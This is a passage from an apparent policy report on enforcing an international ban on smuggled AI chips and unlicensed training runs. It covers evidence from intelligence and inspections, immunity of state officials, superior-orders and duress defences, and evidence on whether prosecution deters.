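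The presiding judge, Walter Wüthrich, criticised both the destruction and the lack of legal help from the United States. The plea bargain he accepted also kept the CIA's work with the family from being examined in open court.

German authorities made a similar bargain over "Sinbad", an informant for the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. A Berlin court sentenced him to three years in May 2009. The Algemeiner's *Startling Revelations From an Iranian Smuggling Case in Hamburg* (2013) quotes a Der Spiegel report that the BND, the legal authorities and the accused had agreed to avoid a main hearing, and that he would leave Germany after the verdict. A guilty plea protects secrets better than any courtroom procedure, but it leaves the evidence untested and lets an agency that employed a smuggler avoid questions about what it allowed him to do.

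### Lerch's first trial

Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer accused of supplying piping for Libya's centrifuges, went on trial in Mannheim in March 2006. His lawyers complained that the court had forbidden them to take notes on secret files and had not told them whether they could use the contents in court, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006). They also objected to the judges' contact with the domestic intelligence agency, which had helped prepare the case, as Dawn's *German on trial over Libya’s N-plan* (2006) reports.

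The judges ended the trial because they discovered that prosecutors and investigators held documents "about which the court knew nothing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reproduces a different explanation from a nuclear trade journal, which says that the trial collapsed after the judges threw out testimony from Tahir, Khan's deputy. Both may have happened, but the missing documents explain the outcome better. Losing a witness would normally weaken the case or lead to an acquittal, whereas hidden documents make it impossible to know whether any verdict would be fair.

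Prosecutors had to start again in Stuttgart, where they settled for a confession. They would have done better to show the Mannheim judges the whole file at the beginning, even if they asked to keep parts of it from the defence.

### Chip locations and intercepted messages

Chip-location data could spare prosecutors many of these problems because it need not come from spies. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, locate a chip by measuring how quickly it answers them. They rate the method highly effective, although it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An engineer could explain it to a jury without revealing any secrets.

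A fast response is stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a landmark within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. If one of the broker's servers responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen. If it takes 40 milliseconds, it could be in China or on a congested network in Malaysia. To prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is in China, prosecutors would need a fast response to a nearby landmark, or other evidence such as a shipping record.

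Intercepted messages are better evidence of what somebody knew, but the rules on using them differ between countries. American prosecutors can use intelligence wiretaps in a criminal trial if they notify the defendant, as they did with Huawei in 2019. A judge decides whether the wiretap was lawful, usually without showing the defence the application for it. British prosecutors generally can't use calls or messages that British agencies intercept, or even suggest in court that an interception took place.

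In the engineer's case, an ECRA conviction would depend on the conversation in which a colleague told him that the servers had come in without an American licence. If the colleague was an American informant, the defence would want to question him. The Supreme Court held in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that the government must name an informant whose evidence would be relevant and helpful to the defence, or risk dismissal. An agency with a source inside a state laboratory would almost certainly rather lose the case than name the source.

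### Could inspectors' findings reach a court?

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which governments would locate chips by combining intelligence with power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits that one member can demand in another member's territory. An inspector who photographed serial numbers in a hidden data centre would be an ideal witness, but could testify only if the agreement allowed it.

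The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement makes it hard to use inspection findings in court. It forbids the agency to share what it learns from inspections with any state, organisation or person except its own board and the staff who need it. The board can publish summaries if the states concerned agree. It can also report a state's violations to the UN Security Council, and such reports often become public. Inspectors have immunity for their official acts, so a court can't force one to testify unless the agency waives that immunity.

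Courts have nevertheless used public IAEA conclusions. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that the Stuttgart court cited the agency's statement that the piping system in South Africa was meant for Libya. The Swiss court relied on an IAEA chronology in the Tinner case. But Lerch, the Stuttgart defendant, had confessed and the Tinners had accepted the indictment, so nobody needed to cross-examine an inspector. Neither case shows that an IAEA report would be enough against a defendant who disputed it.

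The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves more room for argument. Its confidentiality rules let the inspectorate release information with the consent of the state concerned, or under procedures limited to the Convention's needs. A member that receives confidential information may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the Convention. Prosecutors could argue that this includes criminal trials, because passing and enforcing penal laws is one of those obligations. A defence lawyer could answer that states opened their factories to check each other's compliance, not to collect evidence against their own employees.

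The prosecutors' reading is plausible, but an AI agreement should settle the question in its text. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled it for Syria in 2018 by telling the inspectorate to give information to a UN body that prepares criminal cases. An AI inspectorate could likewise hand over serial numbers, power records and photographs, and waive immunity so that the person who collected them could testify. It should also keep sealed duplicates of important data for the defence's experts to check.

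Interviews need stricter limits. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors acted unfairly by using answers a businessman had been legally compelled to give government inspectors. If an AI agreement required engineers to answer inspectors' questions, those answers could guide an investigation but should not be used as evidence against the engineer who gave them.

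Governments may object that such a clause would make them less willing to admit inspectors. The objection is serious for a country with something to hide, and it would be hard to overcome if the inspected state could veto the release of findings, since the engineer's ministry would surely use that power. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, a council that starts with only the United States and China would govern the agreement. If both had to approve each release, American and Chinese engineers would be the safest from prosecution.

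### Rebuilding the case from ordinary records

Prosecutors can often avoid using secret intelligence in court by treating it only as a lead and proving the case with ordinary records. *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (Ricke 2012) describes a case that German customs investigators started from their own research into a company that had supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme, without needing a foreign tip. In November 2005 a court sentenced the man responsible to seven years and three months, far more than most members of the Khan network received.

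Ricke contrasts this with the case of Albrecht Migule, who had exported entire plants for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. German authorities pursued him only under heavy American pressure, and he received a suspended sentence of eight months. Ricke attributes the improvement to tougher laws, better-staffed agencies and more exchange of information within Germany. The comparison shows that investigators can build a serious proliferation case without foreign intelligence. It doesn't prove that domestic evidence leads to longer sentences, because weak laws explain much of Migule's light one.

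The broker's case would suit this method. The company in California has his order, his written promise that the servers would stay in Malaysia, and their serial numbers. Banks have records of the payments from China, and a shipping company has records of the cargo. American export filings show what went to Malaysia. But Avellar and Grunewald note that these filings record shipments over time rather than what is in a building today, and that most data centres do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Investigators would therefore need Malaysia's help to show that the servers had left.

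Agencies can misuse the method if they hide where a case began. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal its tips and recreate the trail of the investigation. A defendant who doesn't know about a wiretap can't argue that it was illegal, or ask whether it recorded anything that helps his case. Prosecutors should at least tell the judge privately about the original source, and disclose anything that helps the defence.

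Ordinary records would be much less useful against the engineer, since his laboratory and his ministry hold most of them. But he might supply evidence himself by presenting a paper at his yearly conference. If the paper gives the model's number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on, an expert can estimate the size of the training run. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he led the run, and his name on the paper would help.

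## State officials, immunity and the defence of orders

Even if a conference paper proves that the engineer led the training run, he could still argue that no foreign court may try a state official for official work, or that he was obeying his ministry. If he has immunity, the case ends before trial. Obeying orders is only a defence, so he would have to argue it in a court that has the power to convict him. There are two kinds of immunity.

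| | Personal immunity | Functional immunity | Superior orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can rely on it | Sitting heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers | Any state official, current or former | Anyone who obeyed a government or a superior |
| Acts covered | All acts, official or private | Official acts | The acts ordered |
| Duration | Until the person leaves office | Permanent | Permanent |
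| Effect | No foreign trial | No foreign trial, with disputed exceptions | Sometimes an acquittal, more often a lighter sentence |
| Who can give it up | The official's state | The official's state | The accused |

Because immunity belongs to the state, the engineer's government could waive it against his wishes.

### The Arrest Warrant case

In April 2000 a Belgian investigating judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis in speeches in 1998, and Belgian law allowed the country's courts to try war crimes and crimes against humanity committed anywhere. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Belgium* (2002), the Court held that the warrant violated Yerodia's immunity even though nobody had arrested him. It reasoned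 that a foreign minister has to travel to do his job, and that the threat of arrest would stop him. The Court found no exception in state practice for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

The Court denied that this put ministers above the law. A minister's own country can try him or waive his immunity, and an international court may have jurisdiction. A foreign court can also try him once he has left office, for acts before or after his term or for private acts during it. The Court did not mention official acts during his term. On a literal reading, functional immunity would permanently protect a former minister from foreign courts for those acts, however serious.

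National courts have since moved away from that reading. In July 2025 France's highest court for criminal cases cancelled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in Syria, because he was still president when French judges issued it. On the same day it allowed an investigation of Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, to continue, ruling that functional immunity does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

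The engineer has never held one of the three top offices, so only functional immunity could help him.

### Nine crimes without functional immunity

The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers who draft proposed rules of international law, has tried to settle which crimes are exceptions to immunity. Draft Article 7 of its *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2025) lists nine: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The last three were not in the 2022 version.

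The list does not include weapons development, smuggling or training AI. Aggression comes closest, but under the Rome Statute it covers only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, not a scientist who builds a weapon for them.

A new AI offence would not fit easily into the Commission's list of exceptions to immunity either. In 2022 the Commission left out terrorism and piracy, partly because it regarded most such offences as "transnational crimes", according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026). An AI treaty that relied on national courts would create a crime of that type. The Commission's special rapporteur, who leads its work on the topic, suggested explaining in the commentary that the list is not exhaustive, but a court would still need evidence that states accept another exception.

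The Commission provisionally adopted the article on 28 April 2026 and all 17 articles on 15 May, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Article 7 is now Article 6. The articles do not bind any state. The UN General Assembly's legal committee was due to consider them in autumn 2026. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, predicted that the Assembly would merely take note of them.

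The Commission usually decides by consensus but had to vote on this article, with 23 members in favour, 4 against and 3 abstaining. The Indian member, Bimal Patel, objected that many of the cases cited in support of it had other explanations, such as the official's state having consented to the trial. Nicaragua's Carlos Argüello Gómez feared politically motivated prosecutions, especially of officials from developing countries.

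Governments are divided too. Fedorov and colleagues report that of the 54 delegations that addressed the article at the General Assembly, eight said it reflected existing customary law, 15 said it did not, and 31 took neither position. The count comes from the Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, who opposed the article and employed Fedorov and colleagues as assistants. The United Arab Emirates called the list arbitrary and asked why it omitted slavery, while 18 states questioned the omission of aggression. Völkerrechtsblog objects that most states have never stated a position and that some may be silent because they believe immunity still applies.

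This dispute matters a great deal to a former torturer but much less to the engineer, because even the article's supporters propose no exception that would cover the engineer's work.

### Official acts on another state's territory

Functional immunity has never reliably protected agents who commit crimes inside the country that prosecutes them. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. France admitted that the agents had acted on orders and argued that New Zealand should therefore release the two its police had caught. They pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and a New Zealand court sentenced them to ten years. France later apologised and paid $7 million in exchange for their transfer to a Pacific island.

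Spies are in a similar position, as the American conviction of the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun shows. But the engineer did all his work in his own country, so a prosecutor relying on the territorial argument would have to claim that using smuggled servers in one country is a crime committed in another.

### Who counts as an official

The Commission defines a state official as anyone who represents the state or exercises state functions. Fife (2026) reports in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, that the committee discussed whether this definition was too broad and considered requiring both criteria, but kept the "or". Officials have functional immunity only for acts in the exercise of state authority, so a court has to examine both the person's status and the acts in question.

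| Person | Official? | Strength of the claim to immunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist employed by a ministry | Yes | Strong if the ministry ordered the work for a public purpose such as defence |
| Employee of a state-owned company | Only if the job involves state functions | Weak if the company was doing ordinary business |
| Contractor | Usually not | Weak, unless the contract delegates a state function |
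| Employee of a private laboratory under government direction | Unsettled | Weak, though secret orders from a ministry would help |

The last case is unsettled because the law on state responsibility treats what private people do on a government's instructions as the government's own act. Lawyers for a private laboratory could therefore argue that its staff share the state's immunity. American courts have been unsympathetic to this argument in civil cases. NSO, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it for hacking users' phones. An appeal court rejected the claim in 2021 because NSO was a private company.

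Turkey's state-run bank, Halkbank, also failed to win immunity. In 2019 American prosecutors charged it with helping Iran evade sanctions by secretly transferring $20 billion of restricted funds, some disguised as payments for food. The bank pleaded not guilty and argued that a state-owned entity is immune from prosecution in another country's courts.

A trial judge and an appeal court both rejected Halkbank's claim of immunity. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the federal statute on foreign states' immunity applies only to civil cases, but it told the appeal court to reconsider whether the common law protected the bank. In October 2024 the appeal court ruled that it did not. The court deferred to the executive branch, which had brought the prosecution, and treated the charges as being about commercial activity. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand a year later, according to The Straits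 Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says* (2026).

Halkbank then avoided trial through diplomacy. In a deferred prosecution agreement announced in March 2026, the bank promised to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to accept a monitor. Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the indictment on 17 June and that the bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. According to the Greek news site Zougla, prosecutors had mentioned Turkey's help in ceasefire talks between Israel and Hamas.

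Mehmet Hakan Atilla, one of the bank's executives, fared worse than the bank. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he served most of a 32-month sentence. An employee of a state-owned AI company could also fare worse than his employer, because his government has more reason to rescue the company than to rescue him.

The rulings also show how weak immunity is in American courts when the government is prosecuting. Manuel Noriega, the former military ruler of Panama, claimed the immunity of a head of state after American troops captured him. An appeal court rejected his claim in 1997, partly because the executive, by prosecuting him, had shown that it did not want him to have immunity. The engineer would have a better chance of immunity before a French judge considering an American extradition request. But Fife reports that the drafting committee left it to the commentary to explain whether a country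 in France's position must apply the Commission's rules on immunity.

### Superior orders from Nuremberg to The Hague

In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers who had helped fire on the lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship their submarine had sunk. They had obeyed their commander, but the judges held that everyone knew such an order was illegal. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter was stricter, allowing orders to reduce a defendant's punishment but never to excuse him. The Tribunal added that the real test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible".

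The Rome Statute returned to something like the older German rule. Under Article 33, orders from a government or superior, military or civilian, excuse a defendant only if he had a legal duty to obey them, he did not know they were unlawful, and they were not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is limited to war crimes and aggression.

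An Israeli military court gave the best-known explanation of the test for manifestly unlawful orders after border police shot dead dozens of villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers had been returning from work, unaware of a curfew. The court wrote that such an order has a black flag flying over it. A soldier is supposed to recognise it without asking a lawyer.

An order to train a large AI model is not obviously unlawful, because its legality might depend on the model's size or on whether the project has a licence. The engineer could therefore show more easily than almost any soldier that the order was not manifestly unlawful. He would have trouble showing that he did not know it was unlawful, since the leader of such a project has probably heard of an international ban on it.

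### Duress

Duress is a different defence because it depends on a threat rather than an order, and either can occur without the other. Under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, the threat must be of imminent death or of serious bodily harm to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must act reasonably to avoid the threat and must not intend to cause a greater harm.

Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, faced both. He admitted helping to shoot hundreds of unarmed Muslim men near Srebrenica in July 1995 and said that his commanders would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three to two, that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people. It can still reduce his punishment, and Erdemović was eventually sentenced to five years in prison.

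The engineer has killed nobody, so duress could excuse him completely. But the threat of losing his job or his flat would not be serious enough. His annual trip to Europe also weakens the defence, because he could have stayed there and asked for asylum. If his government had threatened to torture his family unless he returned, a court would have to take the defence seriously. In an American federal court, he would normally have to prove duress on a balance of probabilities.

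### The engineer on trial in France

Suppose France bans unlicensed training runs above 10^25 FLOP and applies the ban to anyone it finds on its territory. French police arrest the engineer at his conference. He produces the ministry's orders and a statute that made refusing them a crime at home. To convict him, the court would have to accept four premises.

The court must have jurisdiction over work that a foreigner did in his own country. If both countries have joined a treaty that obliges them to extradite or prosecute suspects, prosecutors can argue that his government agreed to that jurisdiction. If his country stayed out of the treaty, France would be punishing him for something his parliament had required, and few governments would accept that for anything short of an atrocity.

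He can be prosecuted only if he also lacks functional immunity. Prosecutors could argue that a treaty banning government projects would be pointless if everyone who worked on them were immune. For now, the defence has the stronger argument, because his offence is not among the nine exceptions and he acted on written orders from a ministry. But if his laboratory is a company that also sells its models to the public, the court might treat the run as commercial.

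The third premise is that his orders do not excuse him. French law has a defence of obeying a lawful authority, but it probably covers only French authorities. Prosecutors could cite *K.-H.W. v. Germany* (2001), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a former East German border guard who, at the age of 20, had obeyed orders and shot a man swimming to West Berlin. The Court reasoned that even a private soldier could not blindly follow orders that flagrantly violated the right to life, which East Germany's own constitution protected.

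On balance, that case helps the engineer, because the guard's orders conflicted with his own country's written law, whereas the law of the engineer's country required the training run. American judges have shown some sympathy for foreigners in the engineer's position, at least in civil cases. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C producers because Chinese law had required them to fix prices.

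Finally, prosecutors must show that he had a real choice. He is a sought-after specialist who travels abroad, so he could probably have left the project before the run began. His lawyers can reply that criminal law rarely expects people to emigrate to avoid committing an offence, particularly one that their own country does not recognise.

The court should release the project leader if his country never joined the treaty. If it did join, and he knew the run was unlicensed, it would be fair to convict him, but with a shorter sentence because he was following orders. A member state cannot cancel its treaty obligations by passing a domestic law, and a project leader who knows of the ban has less excuse than a junior colleague. But the premise about immunity would still fail unless the treaty dealt with immunity.

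### Waiving immunity in advance

Courts have occasionally found that a treaty removed immunity by implication. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London in 1998 at Spain's request. The House of Lords held that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the Torture Convention. Several judges reasoned that the Convention defines torture as something officials do or permit, so immunity would leave almost nobody to prosecute.

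An AI treaty could not rely on that reasoning, because private companies also train large models and a ban would still apply to them if every official were immune. The drafters would therefore have to write the waiver into the text, in a clause that expressly covers governments' own staff. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill similarly includes an express provision binding the Crown.

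The Commission's articles leave room for such a clause and require a waiver to be express and in writing. According to Fife, the drafting committee considered adding that a state may waive immunity on its own initiative or at another state's request. It decided against this because the addition might have suggested that a waiver can cover only a specific case. Members also discussed partial waivers, under which a state might, for example, let its official testify but bar enforcement of a sentence against him.

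Governments have usually been unwilling to go this far for weapons. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention excludes the official acts of a state's military forces, so long as other rules of international law govern them. A government that accepted a waiver for AI would expose its best researchers to arrest, possibly on false charges. Argüello Gómez's concern about politically motivated cases would also apply, since a small country has less power to retaliate for an arrest than the United States or China.

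In return, the government could prosecute foreign engineers on the same terms. If it means to keep its promise, it gives up little, because its staff should not be doing the banned work. Its rivals would also have more reason to believe the promise, since a government planning a secret project would hesitate to risk the prosecution of people it needs.

Without a waiver, the engineer's government would also face an awkward choice, because it could claim immunity for him only by describing the run as its own official act, and so in effect admitting a breach of the treaty. The International Court of Justice suggested in 2008 that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs takes responsibility for any wrongful act involved. Fife reports that the drafting committee thought this point too unsettled to include in the articles. The claim would be useful evidence for the other members whatever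 its legal effect.

Governments would be more likely to accept a narrow waiver, which could cover functional immunity for unlicensed training above the treaty's limit and leave the personal immunity of the three top officials intact. The arresting state would have to notify the engineer's government immediately, as the Commission's articles already require. His government could then ask to try him itself, and the foreign case would pause while it did. If it failed to prosecute him in good faith, the foreign court could resume the case. Without this power, a government could protect its engineer by asking for the case and then doing nothing. The Commission's articles allow resumption for transferred cases, although one view in the drafting committee was that state practice does not support it.

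## Whether the threat of prosecution deters

Waiving immunity would let a foreign court convict the engineer, but the treaty's members would prefer to deter him from starting the training run. Nobody has measured how many people avoid chip smuggling for fear of prison, and there are no prosecutions for unauthorised AI training to study because it is not yet a crime. The closest evidence comes from research on ordinary crime and from studies of Chinese military hackers, Russian scientists and Chinese-born academics in the United States.

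Deterrence means that people decide against a crime because they fear the consequences. A prosecution can also reduce crime without deterring anyone. A broker in prison cannot sell servers, an effect called incapacitation, although a competitor could replace him within weeks. If customs officers seize a broker's servers, the laboratory he was supplying has to do without them, whether or not he is deterred. If a conference withdraws an engineer's invitation after an indictment, the stigma may push him out of the work even if he is never tried.

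These effects are easy to confuse with one another. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes how American prosecutors unsealed charges against the Russian hacker Evgeniy Bogachev just as an international operation took down his network of infected computers. If his thefts fell afterwards, it may have been because he lost the network rather than because the charges deterred him.

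### Chance, cost and gain

In a simple version of the model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, a person commits a crime if the gain is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost:

G > p × C

Every number in the table below is an assumption. The broker buys servers for $30 million and resells them for $36 million. If he is convicted, he loses the $6 million profit and another $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and he serves five years in prison. He would pay $1 million to avoid each of those years. Each engineer earns $200,000 a year more than in their best lawful job, would serve ten years if convicted, and would also pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison.

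| | Gain (G) | Chance of punishment (p) | Cost if punished (C) | Expected cost (p × C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broker, one sale | $6 million | 5% | $13 million | $650,000 |
| State engineer who never travels, one year | $200,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Test engineer, one year with a trip to Europe | $200,000 | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |

On these numbers the broker goes ahead with the sale. He would stop only if he expected a conviction in at least 46 per cent of such sales, and doubling his sentence to ten years would lower that threshold only to 33 per cent. The real chance of conviction is probably much smaller, since even on the most favourable estimate the main American cases cover little more than a third of the smuggled chips by value, and courts have convicted few of the defendants.

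The engineer who never travels faces almost no risk unless his government falls or decides to hand him over. Even a 40-year sentence would raise his expected cost to only $40,000, a fifth of his gain.

The test engineer's yearly trip makes him far easier to deter, but only if he suspects there is a warrant for his arrest. If prosecutors announce the charge, he can cancel the trip and miss only a conference. If they keep it secret, they may catch him, but the charge won't have deterred him while he was doing the work. Prosecutors might deter more people by publicizing that they use secret charges, because anyone who had worked on a banned run would then have to worry about arrest before every flight.

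### Why the chance matters more than the sentence

Research on real offenders gives lawmakers a reason to prefer catching more people to punishing them more harshly, although in the model doubling either the chance of being caught or the punishment doubles the expected penalty. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for lawmakers by the US National Institute of Justice, reports the conclusion of criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the evidence, that the certainty of being caught is a far more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin's companion review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), adds that lengthening already long sentences has a modest deterrent effect at most.

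In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines, even though the jail terms were short. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not.

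The other three studies found no deterrent effect. One examined longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and two examined the tougher penalties that young people face once they become legal adults. In one of those two, young men's average estimate of their risk of jail for stealing a car was about five percentage points higher once they were adults, but the study found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

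On this evidence, the choice between the 20-year maximum in the US superintelligence bill and the life sentence in the British one would make little difference to deterrence. One explanation is that people care less about distant years. If the broker discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a 20-year sentence feels only about 2.2 times as bad as a five-year one. Nagin also suggests that much of what an offender suffers comes from the reactions of family, friends and employers, which start with the arrest, however long the sentence.

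Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. NSI (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity, whereas Nagin points out that its effect is hard to measure and that some people would rather get a prison term over with. If speed matters, slow prosecution weakens deterrence in chip cases. Prosecutors charged the defendants in the ALX Solutions case almost three years after the first alleged export.

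None of the five studies involved smugglers or engineers. The broker plans his deals over months and can read about other brokers' arrests, so he may respond to risk more than a teenage car thief does. The findings give less reason to expect that the threat of prosecution deters the engineer. The certainty of being caught that Nagin describes comes largely from police on the street, and no foreign police force can patrol a state laboratory. The engineer may also face no social disapproval, because his neighbours may admire him for defying a foreign court and his ministry may promote him.

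### Chinese hackers after the 2014 indictment

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking into American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, to steal commercial secrets. It was the first time American prosecutors had publicly blamed a foreign state for hacking in criminal charges. Hinck and Maurer count at least 24 cases by 2019 in which US prosecutors accused foreigners of hacking or online influence campaigns with known or suspected state backing. Police had arrested five or six of the 93 people charged (6 per cent).

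Chinese hacking fell after the first indictment. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China, and found a decline from the middle of 2014. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the peak at more than 70 break-ins in April 2014, the month before the charges. It also compares the 60 to 70 groups that researchers tracked in 2013 with the 13 that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. That comparison exaggerates the fall because, according to FireEye, other Chinese groups were attacking targets in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region during those months.

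FireEye credited other causes as well as the indictment. President Xi Jinping was reorganising the army and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Security companies, including FireEye, had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the US government was considering sanctions. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its own customers.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argue that the hackers probably got better at hiding and that Xi's campaign stopped some of them from working on the side. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent decline in hacking was only a decline in detection. They also note that US officials were reporting large-scale theft again by 2018, and that the benefits to China ran to billions of dollars, far outweighing the loss of holidays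 for a few officers. They suspect that the charges did harm, because naming thieves without punishing them shows that a country can't defend itself. Williams repeated this judgment in *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* (Brookings, February 2020), after the US charged hackers with stealing data from the credit agency Equifax.

Nguyen (2022) takes the opposing view in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation on charges against people whom the United States will probably never arrest. Nguyen argues that publicly labelling hackers as criminals deters those seeking status for themselves or their country, and often those seeking thrills, but not those seeking money. Two Iranians accused of extorting money from American cities and hospitals stopped after prosecutors named them, but North Korea's Lazarus Group kept stealing.

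The distinction is useful but hard to test. Nguyen infers the hackers' motives from their behaviour, and it seems odd to classify two extortionists as thrill-seekers. She acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that the charges caused any decline. If she is right, an indictment would be more likely to deter an engineer who wants international recognition than a broker, whom prosecutors would have to arrest to stop him.

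The arrest of Su Bin may have mattered more than the indictment. Canadian police detained Su, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which aircraft files to steal, in June 2014. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the officers. That reporting comes from a book co-written by John Carlin, who ran the indictment policy and had an interest in its success. But the claim fits Nagin's findings, since Su was in custody.

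The charges probably influenced the Chinese government more than they influenced the officers. They added to the pressure that led Presidents Xi and Obama to agree in September 2015 that neither country would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not hold, and there is no evidence that any officer refused an order for fear of American prosecution. Indicting the test engineer might likewise help diplomats already negotiating with his government, but it would be unlikely on its own to make him resign.

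The broker is more exposed because he needs a bank, a freight company and a supplier in California, and he could lose all three long before a trial. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* describes a group's finding that sanctions work best against the people and companies that supply hackers, because those suppliers depend on the legitimate economy.

### Russian scientists and Western grants

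After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and about one in five said yes. The survey covered 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, according to Ball and Gerber's conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

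Half of the scientists had received Western grants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12 per cent of these recipients would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never received a Western grant. Scientists with only Russian grants were no less willing to go than those without any. This suggests that money alone did not make the difference, and that contact with Western colleagues, or the hope of more contact, may also have mattered.

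However, grant committees did not choose scientists at random, and those who already preferred to work with the West may have been more likely to apply and to succeed. The US State Department funded the survey to evaluate a grant programme it supported. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample missed many of the people who mattered most. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the rest.

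Agreeing in a survey to work in North Korea is also much easier than moving there. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons experts had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most respondents to the survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad, and many felt responsible for how others used their work. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, based on the same survey, found that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests first. This sense of duty may therefore be weaker in AI, where much of the workforce is young.

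### Frightening people who had broken no law

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop the theft of secrets for China. It charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several cases collapsed, including the one against MIT professor Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

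The charges affected many people besides the defendants. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They found widespread fear and anxiety, which led scientists to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. Using the addresses on 2.3 million papers, they also found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving back to China. Better jobs in China could explain some of that rise, and scientists who consider leaving often stay.

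A related study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, into scientists' links with China. It reports that after the investigations began, scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. NIH had suspended two of them from funding for several years, so part of the decline came from lost funding rather than fear.

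These studies measure deterrence of lawful work, since applying for a federal grant is legal and so is most collaboration with a Chinese university. The expected-cost model helps explain why a small number of cases had such a wide effect. A professor in the United States is easy to arrest, has a career to lose and gains little from any one grant, so even a slight risk can deter him. A smuggler who stands to make millions will tolerate much more risk.

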